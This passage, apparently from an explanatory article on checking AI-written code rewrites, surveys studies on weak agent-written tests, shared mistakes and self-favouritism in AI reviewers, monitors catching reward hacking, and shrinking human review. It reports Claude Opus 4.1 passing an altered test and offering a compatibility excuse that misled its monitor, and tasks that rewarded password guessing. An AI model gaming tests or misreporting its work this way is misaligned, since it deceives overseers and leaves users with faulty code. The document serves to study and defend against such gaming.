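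By this measure, 80.2% of the changes were weak. For the averaging function, a weak test might check only that `average(2_000_000_000, 2_000_000_000)` returns something, so the C version, its Python translation and the special-cased version above would all pass.

The figure overstates the problem somewhat, because a change to an existing file may add lines to a test that already has good assertions. Among new files, which avoid this problem, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025, and Codex produced 65% of the submissions, so current agents may do better. The search agreed with human readers on 86.7% of a sample. It can detect that a test compares two values, but not whether the expected value is right.

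Banik and colleagues suggest an automatic check that flags new test files without assertions. Using a reference program is more direct, because the harness can compare complete outputs and the agent does not have to write any assertions. Banik and colleagues class snapshot tests, which compare an output with a saved copy, as weak. A snapshot from the reference does test whether the new program matches it, but a snapshot from the new program only confirms that its output has not changed. Someone still has to make sure the harness can report a failure, for instance by planting faults in the rewrite, as in mutation testing.

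### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

When a second model reviews the work, it may miss a mistake because it would have made the same one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

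Models from the same company agreed on more of their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement on legal questions, where models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

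For example, suppose an author model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer answers the same questions and gets 15 wrong, including 12 of the 20 that the author got wrong. The reviewer accepts the author's answer only if it matches its own.

- Both are right on 77 questions, and the reviewer accepts those answers.
- Both are wrong on 12. If they agree on 60% of these, the reviewer accepts about seven wrong answers.
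- The author alone is right on three, and the reviewer rejects those answers.

The reviewer therefore accepts about 84 of the 100 answers, although only 80 are right, and misses seven of the 20 mistakes. Kim and colleagues explain in this way their finding that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. Code can be wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so the percentages do not apply directly to code. The interceptor experiment showed the same tendency in programs, where agents from different companies made the same mistake about circles.

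AI reviewers may also favour work attributed to their own model family. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, graded work slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written it. No Claude model since Opus 4.7 had done so. Leaving the author's name out of the review is an easy precaution, and using another company's model as the reviewer may reduce the mistakes that author and reviewer share.

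A human reviewer is more likely than a second AI reviewer to add different criticisms, at least for scientific papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI reviewer. The AI reviewers were still useful, because 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct.

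For code, the evidence on catching deliberate gaming comes from ImpossibleBench, where every pass is a known cheat. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, acting as monitors, caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on contest problems. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one missed case, the task was to stop using an outdated database setting, but the altered test required the program to prefer that setting. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did so and said this kept the program compatible with older versions. The monitor accepted the explanation.

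That excuse would be even more convincing in a rewrite, where compatibility is usually the goal. Running the old program would show whether it really behaves that way. A person can also measure a reviewer's reliability by planting stubs and special cases in the rewrite and counting how many the reviewer catches. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, instead plant shortcuts in the task, chosen so that a script can detect when an agent uses one. This avoids relying on an AI judge but detects only the planted shortcuts.

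### What people still review

People are the remaining check, and agents have given them more code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

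| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

For about half of all pull requests, the only human review was an approval without comment, both before and after the change. The share of code changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not suddenly drop. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses unnoticed defects and code that has become harder to maintain. They studied only one company, which had unusually generous AI budgets. They advise companies to set targets for how much code people review, and to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.

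Reviewers can read only a sample of a million-line rewrite. If 1% of the functions contain a shortcut, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer can then have agents search for the rest. If just one function in 10,000 is a stub, the same sample has only a 3% chance of including it.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, the researchers read 400 submissions that their automatic rule had flagged as cheating and found that all 400 were. This shows that the rule rarely flags honest work, but not how much cheating it misses. Measuring that requires reading unflagged submissions too. Vaid's study included a random 10% of unflagged submissions, but language models read them rather than people.

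People can also notice gaming that automatic checks weren't designed to find. While training its 5.1 models, Anthropic found by manual review that some tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. It then audited every task environment of that type and found that around half either rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. Earlier checks had missed these openings partly because they used older, less capable models. A comparison harness can become outdated in the same way, so it is worth telling the strongest available agent to cheat it before a rewrite begins, as Epoch AI did with MirrorCode.
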